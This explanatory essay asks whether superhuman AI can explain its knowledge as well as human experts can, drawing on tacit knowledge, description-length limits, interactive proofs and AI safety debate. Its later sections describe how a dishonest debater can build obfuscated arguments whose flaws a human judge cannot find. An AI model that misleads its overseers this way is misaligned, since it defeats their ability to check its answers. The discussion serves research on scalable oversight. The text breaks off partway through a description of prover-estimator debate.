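# Whether superhuman AI can explain what it knows better or worse than human experts can

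## What it means to put a competence into words

Tacit knowledge guides skilled performance, but its holder has not put it into words or cannot do so. Articulation means turning such a competence into statements that another person can follow and use. Philosophers, sociologists and management scholars have argued for some seventy years about how much of their knowledge human experts can articulate. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence. Some programs already outperform every human at particular tasks, such as chess and Go. The people or institutions that must judge such a system's work (its overseers) cannot simply redo it themselves, so they depend on explanations. Whether those explanations will be better or worse than those of human experts depends a good deal on what one expects an explanation to do.

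For a 2014 study, the sociologist Harry Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor. It disputed that the field's standard instrument, an interferometer whose light travels through a vacuum, could detect the waves at all. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but the group chose not to study it further, and the following year an instrument of that kind detected gravitational waves. The reasons the physicists gave only weakly supported their judgement. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was off, and the journal and the paper mostly cited their own circle. Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that such reasons do not add up to a rule. Someone could build an index of self-citation, but nobody knows what score should disqualify a paper, and Collins and Thorne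 concede that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail the test.

Collins and Thorne also asked nearly twenty chatbots whether vaccines cause autism. The chatbots were built on language models, which are programs trained to predict text, and all of them answered fluently and correctly that vaccines do not. ChatGPT's answer cited the retraction of Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper and the many large studies that found no link. Those are good reasons, but they may have had nothing to do with how the program arrived at "no". Collins and Thorne think the answer reflects the weight of agreement in the written record, or corrections that the companies' staff made by hand.

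### Three kinds of unsaid knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi opened his 1966 account of tacit knowing with the example of recognizing a face, as Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) relate in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but usually cannot say how. A police Identikit, a collection of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, lets a witness convey a face, but only because the witness can match the drawings to the remembered face without putting into words how they do it. Polanyi's slogan for this was "we can know more than we can tell". He thought skilled people attend *from* many details *to* a whole, as someone driving a nail relies on the feeling of the hammer in the palm while watching the nail. A pianist who shifts attention to the fingers falters. For Polanyi, even explicit statements depend on tacit skill, because someone has to understand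 and apply them.

Collins later argued that the word "tacit" covers three different things, which come apart when one asks whether they could ever be written down.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons: nobody asked, nobody thought it mattered, or the people who knew did not talk to the people who needed to know. Collins and Thorne describe an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its layout, mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. Their lasers worked because this kept one wire short and its inductance low. A builder could get this right without knowing what inductance was, though scientists later understood why the layout mattered and wrote it down.

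Somatic tacit knowledge, such as the pianist's fingering, sits in the body and brain. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins held that people can make it explicit only in the sense that a machine can reproduce it. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and newcomers pick it up by living in that community. The physicists' sense of which papers to ignore is an example, and Collins did not expect anyone to make such knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future.

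An AI system could clearly hold the relational kind, since it may have learned things that no one has yet asked it about and that a good question would bring out. The collective kind is in dispute. Collins and Thorne argue that current language models lack it because experts form these judgements by talking within small closed groups, while the models learn from text. They allow that a model able to handle speech might one day sit in on such a group. They also predict that the technology will not exceed human understanding, but the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 cast doubt on that.

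Some evidence also challenges their narrower claim about collective knowledge. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million real judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as paper acceptances, prizes and upvotes on answers. They trained one model to predict the judgements from written criteria alone, and another from both the criteria and the texts. The model that saw the texts did better in every field. Peer review, which is close to the physicists' task, showed one of the largest gaps, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people who took part in a judgement (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues say this is consistent with Collins's collective kind of tacit knowledge, but they don't claim that it is tacit knowledge. Even so, a network seems able to learn part of what a community knows about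 quality from its judgements, without taking part in the community.

### Can a neural network know something tacitly?

The closest thing a neural network has to somatic knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies asked what would justify calling anything in them knowledge. A traditional expert system has explicit knowledge, since a programmer can open its database and read the rule. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit it, and the same outputs can fit several rules. For example, a program that sorts cats from dogs may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. Davies reserved the term "tacit knowledge" for a case between these two, in which a rule is not stated anywhere in the system but describes an internal structure that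 causes its behaviour.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out its three conditions using a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs stand for something.
2. Causal systematicity: one shared mechanism inside the network handles all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail here.
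3. Syntactic structure: all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower share some internal property that routes them to that mechanism.

Davies concluded that neural networks fail the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". Because these patterns don't share an identical property that a mechanism could respond to, nothing guarantees that the same mechanism processes both, and so nothing guarantees systematicity.

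Budding replies that identity isn't necessary. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which similar meanings lie close together, and this closeness may be enough to send similar inputs down similar paths. She cites a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered weights in one middle layer of GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its completions of paraphrased sentences mostly changed to Rome as well, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same, as one would expect if the edit had changed a shared mechanism. Budding acknowledges that these results didn't hold in every case. She also reports that Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, which weakens the claim that the method finds where a fact is stored. Her case is reasonable, but because closeness is a matter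 of degree, it depends heavily on these editing results, which concern one old model.

Davies's sense of "tacit" differs slightly from Polanyi's. GPT-J can complete the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, so the fact can be put into words, but the completion leaves the mechanism behind it unstated. If Budding is right, there is something definite inside a language model for an explanation to describe, though her argument leaves open whether the model can report on it.

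### Explaining how and explaining why

Budding recounts another case, in which an image-recognition network labelled pictures of horses correctly, but researchers found that it was responding to a watermark on all the horse pictures in its training data. A correct label from this network has two true explanations. The process explanation, which describes how the network reached the answer, is that the picture carries the watermark. The justification, which gives reasons the answer is correct whether or not the network used them, is that the animal has hooves, a mane and a long muzzle. The justification, unlike the process explanation, shows that the picture is of a horse. But people need the process explanation to see that the network may fail on horse pictures without the watermark.

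There is a reasonable case for asking a program only to justify its decisions, not to explain how it reached them. A patient choosing a treatment wants to know whether it suits her and why, and a list of the variables that influenced the program doesn't help her with either question. However, each justification can be sound while the decisions are inconsistent with one another. Suppose a program that marks school essays fails one pupil for thin evidence and passes another, whose evidence is just as thin, for clear prose. A teacher who reads either verdict alone may well agree with it. Comparing many verdicts would expose the double standard without anyone examining how the program works, so this example doesn't prove that process explanations are necessary. But comparing past verdicts doesn't help an overseer who needs to know how the program will treat kinds of essay it has never marked.

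A process explanation can be judged on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what actually produced the answer, and on its intelligibility, which is how far a given audience can follow it and use it to predict or judge new cases. An explanation can have one without the other. Suppose a pocket calculator checks whether 9 divides 3,672 by carrying out the division in binary arithmetic and finding no remainder. A log of every switching operation in the chip would have complete fidelity, but almost nobody could use it to judge the next number. A ten-year-old can follow the schoolroom rule that 9 divides a number if it divides the sum of the digits (here 3 + 6 + 7 + 2 = 18), and can apply it to any number. The rule is a valid justification of the answer but a false account of what the calculator did. Unlike the log, it would not reveal a fault in the chip's division circuit. A short account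 such as "it divided and found nothing left over" can have some fidelity and some intelligibility, but it leaves out nearly all the detail.

### Two arguments that pull in opposite directions

The pessimistic argument starts from where an AI system's competence lies.

1. Training spreads the competence of a network over billions of weights, and each weight takes part in many different tasks.
2. Nothing in training forces the structures that do the work to match concepts that humans have, least of all where the system surpasses every human.
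3. An explanation that a human can follow has to be fairly short and has to use concepts that the human has or can learn.
4. So an explanation that a human can follow will leave out or distort much of what makes the system superhuman.

The optimistic argument starts from what an overseer can do to an AI system.

1. A human expert tires, forgets, cannot face the same case twice with a fresh mind, and has a brain that nobody can rewire to test a hypothesis.
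2. An overseer with full access to an AI system can question it without limit, copy it, rerun it on altered inputs, and inspect and change its internal activity.
3. Each of these yields evidence about the competence that does not depend on the system's own account of itself.
4. So overseers can get more of an AI system's competence into words than they can of a human expert's.

A human expert's skill, like a network's, is spread over billions of connections, so distribution alone cannot make AI systems *worse* than people at explaining themselves. The pessimistic argument therefore depends mainly on the mismatch between human and machine concepts. Two physicists have similar training, so a hint from one sets off the right associations in the other, but a network and its overseer may share much less. Budding grants that some structures in a network might guide its behaviour and yet be impossible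 to describe in human concepts, even in principle. She adds that this depends on the vocabulary, since a structure with no everyday name may still have one in a technical language. Much then depends on whether people can learn new concepts from machines.

The optimistic argument has some support from human experts, who often describe their own skill poorly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a test in which language models read expert mathematics tutors' conversations and wrote out the know-how they found there. That text improved later tutoring responses more than the tutors' own statements did, and it worked better for training novices. So a capable reader with enough recorded behaviour can articulate a skill that someone else holds, but there may be no such reader for a superhuman system.

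The optimist's argument is weakest at the step from evidence to words. A million answers to a million questions amount to a copy of the behaviour. Somebody still has to condense them into something a person can hold in mind, and the pessimist expects the loss to occur there. Neither argument establishes how large that loss is, so it has to be measured, and any comparison between human experts and AI systems has to keep four questions separate.

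The natural way to measure how much an explanation conveys is to compare what people can do with it to what the expert or system can do. Spangher and colleagues estimate that written criteria capture at least 85 percent of shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in fields such as creative writing and peer review. However, language models applied most of those criteria, and a human reader might get less from the same words.

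The accuracy of a process explanation is its fidelity to how the system reached its answer. The basic test is to change the factor the explanation identifies. If a watermark is given as the reason a network labels a picture a horse, researchers can remove the watermark and see whether the network still gives that label.

An explanation's usefulness depends on who has to follow it. The laser's circuit diagram explained the device well to anyone who had seen it built, but it misled scientists who had not. Similarly, an explanation that serves a specialist may not help a regulator.

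An overseer may be able to check an AI's answer without being able to check its explanation of how it found that answer. Polanyi believed that discovery needs a tacit sense of where the answer lies. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that solving a problem requires only a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. Chuma and colleagues trace that approach through AlphaGo, a Go program, to AlphaProof, in which a network proposes steps and Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, accepts or rejects them. Lean's test shows whether the proof is right but not why the network looked where it did, because that guidance stays in weights that nobody can put into words. Most explanations come with no such test. If a Go program could say that it chose a move to weaken a group of stones on the left, its overseer could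 not use a proof checker to confirm that this was the reason.

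## How much of a complex skill a short explanation can carry

The pessimistic argument assumes that condensing a skill into an explanation loses a great deal. When the skill is a fixed rule that gives an answer to every case, mathematicians can calculate the smallest possible loss.

Suppose a lender asks every loan applicant the same twenty yes/no questions, such as whether she has a job and whether she owns a home. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, and the lender's rule approves or rejects each one. If the rule is to approve anyone who answers yes to more than half of the questions, that one sentence describes it completely. But if the lender tossed a coin once for each set of answers and wrote the results in a table, someone who wants to know the rule seems to need the whole table, which takes one bit (a single yes or no) per set of answers.

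### Most rules have no short description

The description length of a rule, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the rule's answer for every input. For the majority rule, this is perhaps a few hundred bits. Switching programming languages changes the figure by at most a fixed amount, because a programmer can always add an interpreter that runs one language inside the other, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the rule.

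The coin-toss rule almost certainly has no description much shorter than its table, as we can prove by counting programs. Twenty questions allow 2^1,048,576 different rules. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, for a total of 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits, and each program computes at most one rule. Programs at least ten bits shorter than the table can therefore compute fewer than one rule in 512. The remaining rules need nearly the full million bits, no matter how clever the person describing them is.

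Allowing an explanation some mistakes shortens it less than one might expect. An explanation that may be wrong in 10% of cases works for every rule that differs from it in at most 10% of cases. Of the 2^N rules over N cases, about 2^(0.47N) are that close to it. Covering all the rules therefore takes at least 2^(0.53N) different explanations, and specifying one takes 0.53N bits, or about 557,000 for the lender. In general, an explanation that is wrong in a share *e* of cases needs 1 − H(*e*) bits per case, where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

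| Share of cases the explanation may get wrong | Bits needed for a coin-toss rule over twenty questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,048,576 |
| 1% | about 964,000 |
| 10% | about 557,000 |
| 25% | about 198,000 |
| 40% | about 30,000 |
| 50% | almost none |

At eight bits per character, 557,000 bits come to about 70,000 characters of text, with no pattern to help a reader remember them. The last row requires almost no bits because always guessing "no" is right about half the time.

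### From counting programs to explaining AI

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, used the counting argument to claim that a superintelligent system would make some decisions that nobody could explain, even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. In his example, a neural network approves or rejects mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred facts and all the network's weights would help nobody, but giving only the top two facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. A good explanation would have to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision, which amounts to compressing the model without loss. By the counting argument, no method can do this for every possible input.

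The counting argument shows that most rules have no short description, but not that an AI system's decisions follow such a rule. Yampolskiy considers limiting a system to decisions with short explanations, and objects that it would then have to pass up better ones. That is true only if the best decisions have no short explanation, which he doesn't show. He also makes his conclusion easy to reach by requiring explanations to be completely accurate. If the 98 minor facts almost never changed a verdict, the explanation with two facts would still fail his test, though most applicants would be satisfied with it. He does limit his claim to superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted domains, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is explainable.

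Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned the compression argument into what he calls the complexity gap theorem. If an explanation's description length is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the explanation and the model differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, and it would be shorter than the model's shortest program, which is impossible.

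The theorem is sound, but its assumptions limit what follows from it. A single disagreement between the explanation and the model in a million cases is enough to satisfy it. It also compares the explanation with the shortest description of the model's behaviour, not with the model's size, so a network with a billion weights that had learned the majority rule could still be explained without error in one sentence. No general method exists for computing the length of the shortest description, so nobody can say how wide the gap is for a real network.

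Rao also requires an explanation to give an answer for every input, and he judges it only by whether those answers match the model's. By that standard, the school rule of adding up a number's digits to see whether it is divisible by 9 perfectly explains a pocket calculator doing the same test, even though the calculator uses an entirely different method. The theorem therefore limits how well a short text can predict a system's answers, but not whether it can truthfully outline how the system reached them.

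A short description may also be useless to a person. If a Go program learned only by playing against itself, the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed together determine every weight. The description length of its play is therefore at most the length of those files, however many weights the network has. But nobody could learn to play from the files without running the whole training. Rao uses description length to represent the mental effort of understanding a rule, which leaves out the effort of applying it.

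Two of Rao's stronger claims go further than his proofs. He claims that for nearly every random rule, any explanation even slightly shorter than the table is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. His proof covers only explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, and an explanation that copied three-quarters of the table and answered "no" to the rest would be wrong in only about an eighth of cases. He also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capability, explanations that humans can follow and negligible error. But his proof measures error by the worst single case, so with yes/no answers one mistake in a million counts as much as half a million mistakes. The proof therefore doesn't apply to a regulator who cares about how often an explanation misleads people. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may make contradictory demands, but the article requires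 only that high-risk systems be "sufficiently transparent" for their users to interpret the output.

### Whether the valuable part is the unexplainable part

In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) makes a bolder claim than Rao, who finds a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Cheng argues that the valuable capabilities of a language model are exactly the ones that can't be explained. The argument relies on the history of expert systems, whose builders in the 1980s interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules.

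1. Assume that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model can do.
6. This contradicts the assumption.

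Cheng concludes that whatever language models can do beyond expert systems must be unexplainable.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. Step 4 is true of the systems that people built by interviewing specialists. But the contradiction follows only if step 4 is true of every possible set of rules, including sets that nobody has thought of or could ever write by hand. It isn't, because a language model running on a digital computer is itself a finite list of exact instructions for arithmetic. As Yampolskiy observes, one could in principle convert any network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. That tree would match the network on every input. It is too long to be a good explanation, so Cheng's argument has to rely on compression.

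Cheng argues that a longer explanation wouldn't solve the problem, because if-then rules are discrete and a complex skill is continuous, so no number of rules can capture it. The paper's example is Ding, a cook in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi* who is a master at carving oxen. His best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just applied. Cheng calls this continuous coupling. But the paper is inconsistent, because it also grants that a thick enough manual could in theory describe any skill and that the obstacle is practical.

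A system can be continuously coupled and still have a short explanation. Every planet pulls on every other planet all the time, yet Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. Cheng counts Newtonian mechanics as a scientific breakthrough that approximates a continuous reality in discrete terms. If such an approximation can explain how the planets move, then continuous coupling alone cannot make a language model unexplainable.

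Even the lender's majority rule shows that a skill can be explainable even if it can't be reduced to a manageable set of if-then rules. No single answer decides the outcome, because each answer's effect depends on all the others. If each if-then rule could only list answers that together guarantee approval, the lender would need 167,960 rules, one for each way of choosing eleven questions out of twenty. But the single sentence "approve anyone who answers yes to more than half" can replace them all, because the reader already knows how to count.

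Cheng also argues that a language model can't explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem is about which truths of arithmetic a formal system can prove, and doesn't prevent self-description. Programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete code. A language model that printed its weights would also describe itself fully, though the printout wouldn't help anyone understand the model.

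Cheng's suspicion that explanations miss the valuable part is still partly right. Suppose a Go program and a human professional would choose the same move in nine positions out of ten, and the program wins because of its move in the tenth. The explanation "It plays what a professional would play" is then right 90% of the time but conveys nothing of what makes the program superhuman. So overseers can't infer from a low error rate that an explanation covers the part of the skill they lack. But this example gives no reason to think that the tenth move can't be explained.

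### Skills with structure, and cases that arise

The counting argument applies only to the extent that a skill lacks structure. Rao himself notes that a rule can be explained without error if its description length is within a person's limit.

There is good reason to think that what networks learn is far from random. A network trained on half of a table of coin tosses would do no better than chance on the other half, because the tosses are unrelated. So a network that does well on new cases, as language models regularly do when they answer questions nobody has asked before, must have learned some regularity that connects those cases to the old ones. But a description of that regularity can be far shorter than a table of coin tosses and still be far too long for a person to take in. Researchers have to find out how long it is in practice, partly by looking for structure inside networks.

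How long an explanation has to be also depends on what its reader knows. In the mathematics, an interpreter that translates between two programming languages adds only a fixed length, which Rao treats as negligible for sufficiently complex rules. For people, the background they need may take up most of the explanation. If an AI system's concepts differ from ours, an explanation has to teach those concepts too, although the same lessons might then serve for many explanations.

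An explanation can also be much shorter if it only has to cover the cases that arise. Suppose ten of the lender's twenty questions repeat the other ten in different words. Then only 1,024 sets of answers occur, and even a coin-toss rule over them takes about a thousand bits to state instead of a million. The blog post *The Explainability Trilemma* gives the example of a network that classifies retina scans and behaves oddly only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce. A simple explanation might disagree with the network on those combinations and still match it on every scan a clinic will see.

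Rao has a theorem to this effect for models whose output changes smoothly. One can explain such a model crudely by dividing its possible inputs into small cells and giving one answer for each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. If data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the number of cells depends on those ten dimensions rather than all 1,000. That leaves far fewer cells, but there may still be too many for a human reader. With cells a tenth of a unit wide, ten dimensions give about ten billion. The model would need more structure than smoothness for a person to be able to follow the explanation.

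An explanation can be even shorter if it only has to cover a single decision. A smooth model's output hardly changes among inputs close enough to the one being explained, so a single number can approximate it there. Rao claims that explanations stay short for larger neighbourhoods too, but his proof assumes that a short program could return the right value for each part of the neighbourhood, and does not account for storing those values.

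All of these savings depend on the inputs staying as they were. *The Explainability Trilemma* lists ways they may change: the clinic takes on a new group of patients, the clinic buys a different sensor, or an adversary seeks out inputs on which the explanation fails. This dependence is a serious weakness for an overseer, who often wants an explanation to judge how a system will behave in unfamiliar cases.

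### Explanations that are false in detail

Scientists have long used explanations they know to be false in detail. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses this to defend tools that explain a complex model with a simpler one. Its main example is LIME, which explains a single decision. LIME makes small changes to the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. The equation shows which parts of the input mattered most, such as the face in a picture of a cat.

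Critics object that such tools only produce rationalizations. Fleisher restates their case in three premises: the simple model computes something different from the original, its predictions sometimes differ too, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't give much understanding. He accepts the first two, since nobody would need the original if the simple model matched it perfectly. He rejects the third because many good scientific models have both faults.

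The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they took up negligible space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, and a more accurate equation is available, but learning the law still helps students understand gases better. Biologists use an even less realistic model to explain why vampire bats feed companions that have failed to find blood. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Leaving out the complications of real populations makes it easier to see that bats that return favours do better in the long run.

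Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood is a useful idealization and not just a distortion. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to follow, sets factors to zero to show that they make no important difference, or suppresses real influences to bring out the one of interest. He finds all three in LIME. For instance, a rejected loan applicant mostly wants to know which small changes would have altered the result, and LIME ignores large changes.

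This is a good reply to the view that an explanation is worthless unless it is perfectly accurate, and it weakens Yampolskiy's definition in particular. But physicists can trust the ideal gas law because they have measured real gases and know when it fails. Users of AI explanations often don't have such knowledge. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP, a similar tool, may pick out different factors as most important to the same decision, and that adversaries can fool some of these methods. So he has removed an objection in principle, but users still have to test whether a given explanation is a helpful simplification or a mistake. What counts as helpful also depends on the user, since an overseer may most need to know about the large, unlikely changes that LIME leaves out for the applicant's sake.

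### The same argument applied to brains

The counting argument and Rao's theorem apply to any rule, whether a network or a brain follows it. Yampolskiy and Cheng, who use such reasoning to reach the most pessimistic conclusions about AI, both accept this. Yampolskiy calls people "black boxes" too, and cites experiments on split-brain patients who made up reasons for what they had already done. He regards unexplainability as a limit on all sufficiently complex intelligences. Cheng describes the brain as a continuously coupled system of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that cannot fully explain its own workings.

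How much of a skill a short explanation can carry depends on the skill's description length, which nobody has measured for a surgeon or for a language model. The number of connections in a brain or network is a poor substitute, because it measures the size of the system that has the skill. Judged by that number alone, human experts would be worse at explaining what they know. Fleisher wrote in 2022 that some of the largest networks had hundreds of billions of connections, and Cheng's figure for the brain is several hundred times higher.

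To rank AI systems below human experts, the pessimist would need to show that greater skill requires a longer description. Rao's argument about regulation relies on the fact that a more capable model's description *can* be arbitrarily long, but it does not have to be. For example, a child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve knows 144 products, but not thirteen times seventeen. The instruction to add up one number as many times as the other is much shorter than the tables, and it works for every pair of whole numbers.

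## What a weaker questioner can learn from a stronger answerer

An overseer who can question an AI system can ask about the case in front of her and choose each question based on the last answer, so she doesn't need a single explanation of the system's whole skill. But the system may be far more capable than she is, and she may have no reason to trust it.

Computer scientists have studied this problem since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power about a claim. The method must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier if the claim is true, and prevent any prover from doing so, except with some small probability, if the claim is false.

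### Certainty without a reason

In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots with two lines at each dot, but they are not isomorphic, because the triangles form two pieces and the hexagon only one. This is easy to see with six dots, but there are about 10^158 ways to match the dots of two graphs with a hundred dots each. A prover can show that two such graphs are isomorphic by giving the right renaming, which is quick to check. But nobody knows a way to give a comparably short proof for every pair that is not isomorphic.

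A verifier can still check that claim by asking questions:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the names of its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs she started from.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim. Otherwise she starts again with a new coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, shuffled copies of the first look exactly like shuffled copies of the second, so even an unlimited prover can only guess, and it will be right half the time. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

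After 20 correct answers the verifier is almost certain that the graphs differ, but she has no idea why. The prover never mentions, for instance, that one of them is in two separate pieces. The prover only said "first" or "second" 20 times, and she knew each answer before she asked. According to EPFL's lecture notes *Computational Complexity*, a verifier who follows these rules learns nothing except that the claim is true, which makes this a zero-knowledge proof. A record of the conversation wouldn't even convince a colleague, who couldn't know that she had kept her coin tosses secret. She has very strong evidence for the answer, but neither a justification nor a process explanation.

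Interactive proofs also work for many problems that don't involve graphs. Lecture notes from MIT give the main result as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a fast verifier in this way, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Fast" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) One such problem is working out which player wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, if both play perfectly. A computer could work through every possible game, reusing the same memory for each, but in practice it would never finish. So a verifier who could never work out the answer herself can learn it from a prover she doesn't trust, in a manageable number of questions.

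The theorem assumes a prover with unlimited computing power, a verifier who never makes a mistake, and a question stated in mathematics. The proofs behind it turn the question into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like whether a drug trial was well designed.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one system's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the judge asks where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might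 never have thought of the passport, but she can assess each point once a debater raises it. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

A mathematical example shows how much work this can save the judge. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. Alice lies and says there are 78,499. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and she gives 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. Her two figures must always add up to the one Bob has just challenged, so at least one of them is false every time. After 20 rounds, only one number is left, and Alice has made a false claim about whether it is prime. The judge has checked some addition and tested one number, without counting any primes. Doubling the range to two million would add only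 one round.

Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and a fast judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. If a single system instead presents an answer with evidence and the judge checks it alone, she can settle only problems in NP, whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because human judges make mistakes, and they leave it to experiments to test whether lying really is harder in debates judged by people.

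Debate also needs very little of the judge's time, at least in theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow. For a computation of about a million elementary yes/no steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob picked. She then checks that step by reading three more bits, which give the result Alice wrote there and the two values it depends on. These 23 bits are enough to settle the dispute. As in the graph protocol, the judge learns almost nothing about why the answer is right, because the reason lies in the whole computation, or the whole tree of possible arguments, and she sees only one branch.

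### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to count the primes himself to know which of Alice's figures is false. This is possible in the theorems because they assume both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number has factors besides one and itself but doesn't reveal them, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can argue that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is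 false but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

The honest debater can respond with a proof that the quick test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can then make the same objection to the proof that the honest one made about the factors, that it has an error somewhere but he can't say where. The judge now has two arguments, each with a defender who says it is sound and a critic who can't identify a flaw. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could tell the two apart in this case, because errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of the number. But they found no way to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart for the physics problems.

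In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and argues that the claim supports his answer. He then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, either he is defending something true or he has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw ruins it, a judge who checks 30 of them has a 3% chance of finding the flaw. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 30 checks of a failed argument will find a flaw about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They also think many important decisions have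 no such argument.

Tacit knowledge is a large part of the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much more rarely write an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step. The expert's reasons rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, and the expert may trust those concepts from experience rather than argument. Even an honest debater may therefore have to give a justification that doesn't match how he found the answer, instead of a process explanation. For an AI system, the concepts that let it answer quickly might also be useless for spotting an error in the long version of the argument that a human can follow, so the system could be superhuman at the task and still be a poor critic of arguments about it.

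### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. However, debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a human can judge, and that argument may be far too long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing what the critic has to do.

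In one debate protocol, a system called the prover splits its claim into subclaims. A second system, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and indicates whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches one simple enough for a human to judge. The prover receives a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it got the direction of the error right.

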